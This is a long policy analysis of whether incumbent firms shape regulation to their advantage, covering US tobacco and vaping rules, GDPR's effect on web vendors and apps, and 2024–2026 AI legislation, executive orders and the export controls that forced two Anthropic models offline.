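The rivals objected mainly to the limits on advertising. Marlboro was already the best-known brand, so the limits would do it little harm, while smaller brands needed advertising to win customers from it. Soon after the act passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to overturn its marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join them.

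The act also required companies to get the FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product, but it exempted products that were on sale on 15 February 2007. A company could avoid the full review for a newer product by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Existing cigarettes, including Marlboro, could stay on sale without any proof about their effect on health, while a less harmful replacement would need a lot of evidence. The exemption also covered rivals' existing brands, but the company with the largest sales benefited most.

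Philip Morris also had reasons for working with regulators beyond hurting its rivals. A company that hopes to sell less harmful products benefits from a regulator that can confirm they are less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of internal documents, found that the company was preparing for regulation while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. A 1999 presentation called harm reduction a "critical regulatory issue" and said it was "desirable to work with regulators" on questions such as how to measure people's exposure to smoke.

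### What public-health groups won

The act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes and stopped companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild". It let the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain, including a limit on nicotine, though not zero. It also provided for picture warnings on half of the front and half of the back of each pack. The flavour ban exempted menthol, which helped Lorillard, the maker of the leading menthol brand, even though the company opposed the act.

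Some campaigners thought this was a bad bargain. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, published in *PLoS Medicine* in 2009, objected that the act preempted state rules on product standards and labels. It also objected that the act required the FDA to consider whether each of its rules was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled products. Companies could use both requirements as grounds for lawsuits.

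Lawsuits have blocked the picture warnings, though on other grounds. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that an appeals court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012, after companies argued that the warnings violated their right to free speech. The FDA issued 11 new warnings in 2020, and companies sued again. In August 2026 another appeals court upheld a delay of the new warnings. The court found that the agency could adjust the existing warnings but had probably exceeded its powers by adding two, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. The FDA did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025.

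States kept the power to restrict sales, and in 2020 California banned the sale of flavoured tobacco products. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Hidden Agenda* (2024) reports that Altria and Reynolds sued and that tobacco companies spent $21 million collecting signatures for a referendum, which delayed the ban by 22 months. Voters then upheld the ban. Altria had supported federal regulation, but it did not support stricter state rules.

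The act does not seem to have enlarged Marlboro's lead. Altria reported that the brand had about 42 per cent of the market in 2009 and about the same in 2023, though the act may have stopped rivals from reducing that share. Even if Philip Morris got the exemption it wanted, the public gained protections that no federal agency could have given it in 2008. This would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public is better off with the act than without it. It is harder to say whether Congress would have passed a stronger act without Philip Morris's support. Earlier bills to give the FDA these powers had failed for years.

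### What a vaping company has to prove

Tobacco companies' entry into vaping cannot have caused the review requirement, because the requirement dates from 2009 and Lorillard bought its first e-cigarette brand in 2012. The FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. Products that were on sale in February 2007 are exempt, but hardly any e-cigarettes were, so nearly all needed permission.

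Altria tried to prevent this. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that the company drafted a bill to weaken the FDA's power over e-cigarettes, and that Representative Tom Cole introduced a bill copied from the draft. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have set a later exemption date so that e-cigarettes already on sale could avoid the review. Small vaping companies would have benefited too, so at this point Altria was asking for a rule that was weaker but favoured large firms less.

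An applicant must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In practice, it must show that the product helps adult smokers quit or switch and does not attract teenagers (Perrone 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). For flavoured products, the FDA has usually also wanted evidence that they help adults more than tobacco-flavoured ones do.

An invented example shows why the comparison with tobacco flavour matters. Suppose smoking does 10 units of harm to each user and vaping does 1. A mango e-cigarette persuades 10,000 smokers to switch, which prevents 90,000 units of harm. But a tobacco-flavoured one would have persuaded 9,500 of them anyway, so the mango flavour prevents only 4,500. If it also attracts 4,000 teenagers who would not otherwise have used nicotine, it causes 4,000 units of harm. The flavour then prevents 500 more units than it causes,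 but if 56 of those teenagers go on to smoke instead of vaping, it does more harm than good.

In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first vaping flavours other than tobacco and menthol. They came from Glas, a newcomer whose device works only after users verify their age with an official identity document and pair the device with a phone. Smokers who tried Glas products in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely. However, Perrone reports that the results for the mango and blueberry flavours were not statistically significantly different from those for a tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that Glas did not need to prove extra benefit for adults, since the age lock made use by teenagers unlikely.

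That reasoning is sound if the lock works. In the example, a lock that kept out all 4,000 teenagers would leave only the benefit to smokers. But an older brother could unlock a device and give it to a younger sibling, along with his phone. The device makes random biometric checks to prevent this, but only data from ordinary use will show how well they work.

### Who got permission

GAO's *Tobacco Products* reports that the FDA received just over 1,000 applications for tobacco products of all kinds in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021. It had finished reviewing all but about 132,000 of those by the end of 2025. Reviews took an average of 507 days from 2018 to 2025, although the 2009 act gives the agency at most 180 days to decide on a new product.

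The total overstates how many companies applied, because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. In 2021 the FDA refused to file applications for about 4.5 million products from a single company, JD Nova. According to the FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications*, a refusal to file means that a preliminary scientific review found necessary information missing, not that the agency judged the product harmful.

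The FDA has authorised very few products. *Final Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products*, from a retail trade group, puts the total at 39 vaping products and 26 nicotine pouches (small packets that users place under the lip).

| Authorised e-cigarette brand | Owner | How the owner got the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Vuse | Reynolds American, part of British American Tobacco | Launched it |
| NJOY | Altria | Bought it in 2023 |
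| Logic | Japan Tobacco | Bought it in 2015 |
| Juul | Juul Labs | Launched it |
| Glas | Glas | Launched it |

Most of the authorised pouches also belong to cigarette companies. Zyn belongs to Philip Morris International, which separated from Altria in 2008, and on! belongs to Altria.

NJOY was still independent when the FDA first authorised one of its products in 2022. The cigarette company Altria bought it the following year for about $2.75 billion. The FDA's review let a few newcomers through, but passing it made them valuable, and cigarette companies could afford to buy them.

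Some courts have objected to the burden on smaller companies. In June 2026 a federal court in Florida ruled that the FDA could not stop sales of ZEO nicotine pouches. According to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*, the agency had probably acted illegally by requiring costly tests without analysing their effect on small businesses.

### What teenagers use

In 2019, 27.5 per cent of US high-school students said they had vaped in the past month. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 7.1 per cent, and it was 5.2 per cent among middle-school and high-school students together, according to *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026).

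The remaining users may be more dependent. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, reports that the share of young vapers who vape daily rose from 9.4 per cent in 2014 to 35.4 per cent in 2025. Seaman Jones and colleagues found 27.5 per cent in the same 2025 survey, so they probably defined daily use differently. Only 36 per cent of invited schools took part, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

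The premarket review probably explains little of the decline, because most teenagers who vape still use products that never passed it. Seaman Jones and colleagues found that 64.1 per cent of young vapers, who could name more than one brand, had used Geek Bar, an unauthorised Chinese brand, while 15.9 per cent had used Vuse. Other policies also changed, such as the national minimum age for buying tobacco, which Congress raised to 21 in December 2019.

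Nicotine pouches show the opposite pattern. Their use among students rose from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 1.7 per cent in 2025, and 69.2 per cent of young users had used Zyn, the best-known brand from an established firm. The FDA authorised Zyn in January 2025, just after the survey began, so most of the growth came while the company was selling pouches without permission.

### Whether poor enforcement undid the protection and the advantage

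The unauthorised market is large. GAO cites an estimate of more than 6,000 e-cigarette products on sale in June 2024, most of them unauthorised. The Justice Department helped to seize 3 million unauthorised e-cigarettes that October. These figures do not measure the unauthorised share of sales, but the brands teenagers use suggest it was high, at least among the young.

Suppose a vaping market produces $1 billion of profit a year. An authorised company earns 30 per cent of it, and unauthorised sellers earn the rest. The company has spent $50 million on the studies for its application. If inspectors shut down every unauthorised seller and the company won half of their business, it would gain $350 million a year and recover the cost of the studies in less than two months. If inspectors removed only a tenth of unauthorised sales and the company again won half, it would gain $35 million a year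 and need about 17 months. Products that nobody had reviewed would still earn $630 million a year.

So weak enforcement reduces both the protection the rules give the public and the advantage they give large firms. It also gives health campaigners and tobacco companies a shared interest in action against illegal sellers, much as Baptists and bootleggers both support Sunday closing laws.

Tobacco companies and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids still disagree about which products should be illegal. The companies have promoted state bills to create registries of the products that shops may sell. The Campaign says that these bills are meant to eliminate competitors and would let shops sell products whose applications are still pending, although federal law forbids it. It also says there is no evidence that registries reduce youth use. A registry could give inspectors a list to check against,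 but the FDA already publishes a list of authorised products.

In May 2026 the FDA adopted a similar policy nationally, announcing that it would not prioritise action against certain unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches if their makers had applications under review. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some enforcement officials learned of the policy only the night before, and that the agency skipped the usual public comment period. Industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained about the FDA's commissioner for months beforehand. This suggests influence, but AP does not identify who wrote the policy or which companies asked for it.

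Health groups sued in July to overturn the FDA's policy. They argue that thousands of products could now stay on sale indefinitely, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026). Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the company that makes Naked 100, a flavoured e-liquid, wants to defend the policy in court because its products could otherwise be taken off the market. The policy helps companies of any size that have a pending application, but not those that never applied.

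Cigarette companies have also challenged the review process in court. In September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries, NJOY and the pouch maker Helix, sued the FDA in Texas for missing the 180-day deadline. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that a Reynolds subsidiary has asked to join. The companies say delays hold back their products by years while illegal Chinese products flood the market.

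Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) supports their position, arguing that smokers need alternatives and that cigarettes do not have to meet the same requirements as those alternatives. Altria has donated to the magazine's parent foundation, but the point about cigarettes is correct. The exemption that Philip Morris accepted in 2009 now protects its cigarettes from competition from both Altria's newer products and other firms'.

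The lawsuit suggests that the review has not given much of an advantage to the companies thought to benefit from it. A company profiting from a barrier would have less reason to challenge it. But Altria may only want faster decisions on its own applications, which would not help a competitor that cannot afford to apply.

Smaller vaping companies have had some success in court too. In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned FDA refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). The court held that the FDA's repeated refusals amounted to a rule and that the agency should have asked for public comment before adopting it. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* notes that the FDA can still adopt the rule properly.

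On 28 September the FDA (2026) said it would consider replacing its review framework, citing the Texas lawsuit and the illegal market. If it reduced the evidence every applicant needs, the rule would become weaker but also favour large firms less. If it only decided faster, public protection would stay the same, and customers might have more legal alternatives to unauthorised products.

### Websites after the EU's data protection law

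The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a large company's worldwide revenue. Most websites send data about their visitors to outside vendors that supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A website that fears a fine may drop some vendors but keep the large ones because it trusts their lawyers to ensure they comply.

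*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase occurred among vendors that use personal data, and came from the larger market shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

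Concentration here is the sum of the squares of each vendor's market share. For three vendors with 50, 25 and 25 per cent of a market, the sum is 3,750. If their shares change to 60, 20 and 20 per cent, it rises about 17 per cent to 4,400. A large vendor can lose some websites and still gain share if its rivals lose a larger proportion of theirs.

The 15 per cent fall is a rough measure of protection, since fewer companies were receiving visitors' data. But it does not show how much data the remaining vendors collected or what they did with it. A visitor whose data goes only to Google may have gained very little if Google already held the most data about them.

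By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, and lasted only among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. This looks like the vaping market, where the protection and the large firms' advantage both depend on enforcement. But the study compares the same websites before and after a single date, so other events in those months could explain part of the rebound.

### Apps that left and apps that never launched

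In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

A fall in launches can hurt users even if most new apps are bad, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. If one new app in 100 becomes popular, 1,000 launches produce ten popular apps and 500 produce five. If developers could predict success, they would cancel only the apps that would fail, and users would lose nothing.

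Janssen and colleagues modelled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus by about a third in the long run. Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

That estimate leaves out the value of privacy. A law that reduced the average person's surplus from apps from $90 to $60 a year would still be worth having if that person valued the extra privacy at more than $30 a year. If an app disappeared because it had been secretly selling its users' locations, the law succeeded, but the model counts the app's exit as a loss. The study does not mainly compare large developers with small ones, so it is better evidence about the cost of the rules than about whether they favour large firms.

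Researchers could measure the benefit by testing whether apps that stayed on the market collected less data than before, or whether people whose data the law covers suffered less fraud than similar people elsewhere. They could also offer people a choice between a free app that tracks them and a paid one that does not, although many will not understand what the tracking involves.

### Which firms pay most to comply

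Both studies examine one law. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Trebbi and colleagues, covers the whole US economy from 2002 to 2014. It combines records of the jobs in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on complying with government rules. The 1.34 per cent figure given earlier comes from this study. A safety inspector's job, for example, might be mostly compliance, while a cook's might involve hardly any.

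Compliance costs as a share of wages peak in workplaces with around 500 employees. If these costs were mainly fixed, as in the example of the $5 million rule, the share would be highest in the smallest workplaces and fall steadily with size. Many US laws exempt small employers, which could explain why the smallest workplaces spend a smaller share. Workplaces with more than about 500 employees can spread the fixed costs over more staff.

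The study counts only wages, so it leaves out important costs such as outside lawyers, software and equipment. Small firms may rely more on outside help, in which case the study understates their burden. Wage records also can't show the cost to firms that never opened because the rules were too expensive. The study does not measure what the rules achieved.

If this pattern holds, exempting small firms will not remove the advantage that the rules give large ones. The burden would fall most heavily on companies that have outgrown the exemption but are still too small to spread the cost, and these are often the most likely to challenge the largest firm. A legislature could phase in the requirements as a company grows, or base them on how much harm its product could do.

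## AI: what the largest companies asked for and what rules followed

California and New York have tried something like both ideas. Their AI safety laws cover only models that take enormous computing power to train, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Both laws require less than a 2024 California bill that several of the largest AI companies opposed and the governor vetoed.

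The companies have often disagreed, so a claim about what "the AI industry" wanted is usually wrong about at least one of them.

| Company | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Mostly left to trade groups | Lobbied for it | Signed | Not a signatory |
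| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Refused | Signed |
| Amazon | Mostly left to trade groups | Lobbied for it | Signed | Not a signatory |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Signed | Signed |

The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the third column are based on a June 2025 Financial Times report that their lobbyists were pressing senators to pass the ban.

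### OpenAI's call for licences

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licences for the most capable models the same month. Google preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

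Meta was giving away its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could run the models. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. A licence could raise rivals' costs. But Altman had also told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, and a licence based on capability would have bound OpenAI before almost anyone else. Congress never drafted the law, so we cannot tell which companies it would have burdened most.

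By May 2025 Altman had changed position. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By then OpenAI had more serious competitors and the country had a president who disliked AI regulation, either of which could explain the change.

### The European Union's act, code and delay

OpenAI was asking for lighter treatment in Europe before Altman's first testimony. The EU was writing its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and some drafts would have put general-purpose models in that category. The TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company sent officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments.

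The final act of 2024 set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of models with openly available weights are exempt from some of the paperwork. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

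OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but became subject to new binding duties. Like the large American companies, France and Germany, home to the newcomers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, wanted lighter rules. In late 2023 the two governments tried to replace the duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, but failed.

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to show providers how to meet these duties. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

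The companies had more success with timing. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, asked the EU to pause the act. A week later more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The first group of duties had been due in August 2026, so people lose 16 months of protection. The second was delayed by a year.

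The delay temporarily weakened the rules but did not favour large firms, since it relieves companies of every size. The EU also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Since so many different companies asked for the delay, it is poor evidence of any one company's influence.

### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

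SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as an attack on the power grid, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with such risks. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators removed a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made versions of both changes in August 2024. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

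This is unusually clear evidence of a company's influence, because Anthropic's request was public, it came before the changes, and the bill's earlier text shows what legislators had been planning. The changes weakened the bill for every developer it covered and had no special effect on Anthropic's rivals.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Its threshold was meant to protect small developers, but he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had campaigned against the bill, but so had many start-ups and investors. Without records of how Newsom reached his decision, it is hard to say how much any of them influenced it.

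### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making developers more transparent. Three months later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

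The law has one threshold for the model and one for the company. The model threshold is again 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach it. The company threshold is $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

| Invented developer | Training operations | Revenue | Duties under SB 53 | EU presumes systemic risk? |
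|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | All | Yes |
| Start-up | 3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Incident reports and basic information on each new model | Yes |
| Bank with its own model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | None | Yes |
| University laboratory | 10²⁴ | None | None | No |

The revenue threshold eases the problem of mid-sized firms, because a start-up that can pay for 10²⁶ operations is hardly small. But it also leaves a gap in protection, because the start-up does not have to publish a safety plan even if its model is as capable as the technology company's and so could do as much damage.

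Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Trade associations representing the large technology companies opposed the bill. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety plans already, so SB 53 required little new of them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For the technology company in the table, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California previously had no rules specific to these risks, so SB 53 is stronger than what came before, but it is much weaker than SB 1047. Where it treats companies differently, it is stricter on the large ones.

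In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies asked the governor, Kathy Hochul, to change it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53, with the same $500 million threshold, and lower the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and takes effect in January 2027.

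| Measure | Companies sought | Outcome | Binds | Small developers exempt? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft: no automatic high-risk label | Separate duties for general-purpose models | Every provider, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | No | Stronger |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Google, Meta, OpenAI: no bill. Anthropic: a narrower one | Veto | Nobody | Would have been | No change |
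| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: passage. OpenAI: credit for complying elsewhere | Safety plans and incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | From some duties | Stronger, slight tilt against large firms |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic: supported the aim. Trade groups: changes | Much like SB 53 | Much the same | From some duties | Stronger, slight tilt against large firms |
| EU delay, 2026 | Large and small firms: a pause | 12 to 16 months | Firms of every size | Delay applies to all | Weaker until the new dates |

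The last column compares each measure with the law before it, but both state laws are weaker than the bills legislators first wrote. People who say the companies accepted regulation and people who say they gutted it often compare the same law with different baselines.

### The fight over state laws

Much of the companies' lobbying has been about who should write the rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that it was too blunt for such a fast-moving technology. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

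The ban would have overridden state rules without replacing them with federal ones. If it had passed before SB 53, it would have been a clear case of large companies winning weaker rules. The vote suggests that four of the world's richest companies and a sympathetic White House can lose badly, although child-safety campaigners and Republican governors had joined the opposition.

President Trump then tried an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. DWT (2025), a law firm, lists the "patchwork" of differing state rules as the first of the order's three concerns. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that the order directed the attorney general to sue states over AI laws and attached conditions to some federal funding. The order also called on Congress to preempt state AI laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final version limited that call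 in ways an earlier draft had not, after opposition from critics including Republicans in Congress. The order proposed exempting some state laws from preemption, including those that protect children.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applied. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would set federal rules for AI and temporarily preempt some state rules (Pillsbury). If Congress passes the draft, whether preemption weakens protection will depend on the federal rules that come with it.

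### Money for the midterms

Some of those who lost the Senate vote began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national AI policy instead of state laws, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, with his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

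By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into its own political groups, largely for state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These sums were raised or committed before most of the campaign, so they understate what the groups had by November.

The Democrats won the midterms, but we can't tell from the overall result whose money worked, because Leading the Future and Public First Action had each supported candidates from both parties and most voters had other concerns. Researchers could compare how the winners vote on AI bills in 2027 with the votes of similar members whom neither side funded. Until then, the donations show how much preemption is worth to the donors, but not whether the money affected the rules. They also make OpenAI's position harder to judge, because its president was helping to fund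 a campaign against the author of a law the company had publicly welcomed.

### The June order on early access

Federal policy changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made such agreements in 2024.

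On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence.

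The main change during drafting was to the length of access. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final limit was about four-fifths of the way from 90 days to 14. This is a reasonable sign of industry influence, though BGR does not name the companies, and an administration that disliked regulation may have wanted a shorter period anyway.

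An invented example shows why the companies cared. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day for 100 days, until a rival released a better one. If a review delayed the model's release by its full length but did not delay the rival's, a 90-day review would cost the developer $900 million of its $1 billion, a 30-day review $300 million and a 14-day review $140 million. A start-up earning $100,000 a day would lose the same shares of its revenue. Because the cost rises with sales, large firms resist this kind of rule in Macedoni and Weinberger's model. The real cost should be lower, because a company can do its own final tests during the government's review.

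### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, probably because an online service cannot easily tell foreigners from Americans.

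RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a suspected "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The models returned on 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. Altman called the limit "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a full release.

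In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events add up to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The government asks for early access, has punished one company, and then got another to wait for its approval. Conservatives and libertarians reached the same conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described an involuntary system of advance approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the system looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything from the Biden administration.

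A licence normally requires a company to get permission before selling something and penalises it for going ahead without it. OpenAI's wait for the go-ahead fits the permission requirement well. The action against Anthropic is less clearly a penalty for skipping that step, because it came after the release and partly concerned a specific suspected flaw, more like the recall of a faulty car. But even if the government only meant to order a recall, a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for 19 days has good reason to ask permission before its next release. The clearest evidence against calling this a licence would be a company that released a covered model against the government's wishes and suffered no consequences.

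The administration may also have acted against Anthropic for other reasons. The company had refused to loosen safeguards on military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had signed agreements with the Pentagon. If the export controls were punishment for the dispute, they resemble the threats against firms that McChesney described more than safety regulation. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and also had to wait. They do not rule it out, because OpenAI never had to withdraw a product.

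OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, and three years later it got something similar. By then the company no longer wanted licensing, and the government acted after a rival's model alarmed officials, so the result should not be credited to OpenAI's lobbying.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House showed companies the voluntary framework on 4 August and declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also lists Google. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

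According to Nolan, it reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security, but officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. Limiting their access could be difficult for AI companies, since they use unreleased models in their own work.

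Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which could help or hurt their developers when they compete with closed models. A company that publishes its weights avoids the review and can release sooner, which helps it catch up with the leaders. But banks and government departments may prefer a closed model that officials have examined, and some open-weight developers told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could check whether cautious customers moved from open to closed models after August 2026.

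The exclusion also makes the protection incomplete, because some of the models that worry U.S. officials most are open-weight releases from Chinese companies, and a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who may see it. There are reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them would show attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests secret and still publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

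Uncertainty also hurts companies. By late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss found no overarching set of federal AI regulations while the two Anthropic models were still withdrawn. Two bills would replace the current arrangement with published law. The FRONTIER Act would put a civilian-led body in charge, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests.

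| Measure, 2026 | Companies sought | Outcome | Binds | Small developers exempt? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Some in industry: 14 days' access | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Nobody on paper | Depends on a classified threshold | No binding rule |
| Export controls, 12 June | Anthropic: open release | Two models withdrawn until 1 July | Anthropic | Aimed at one company | Stronger for 19 days |
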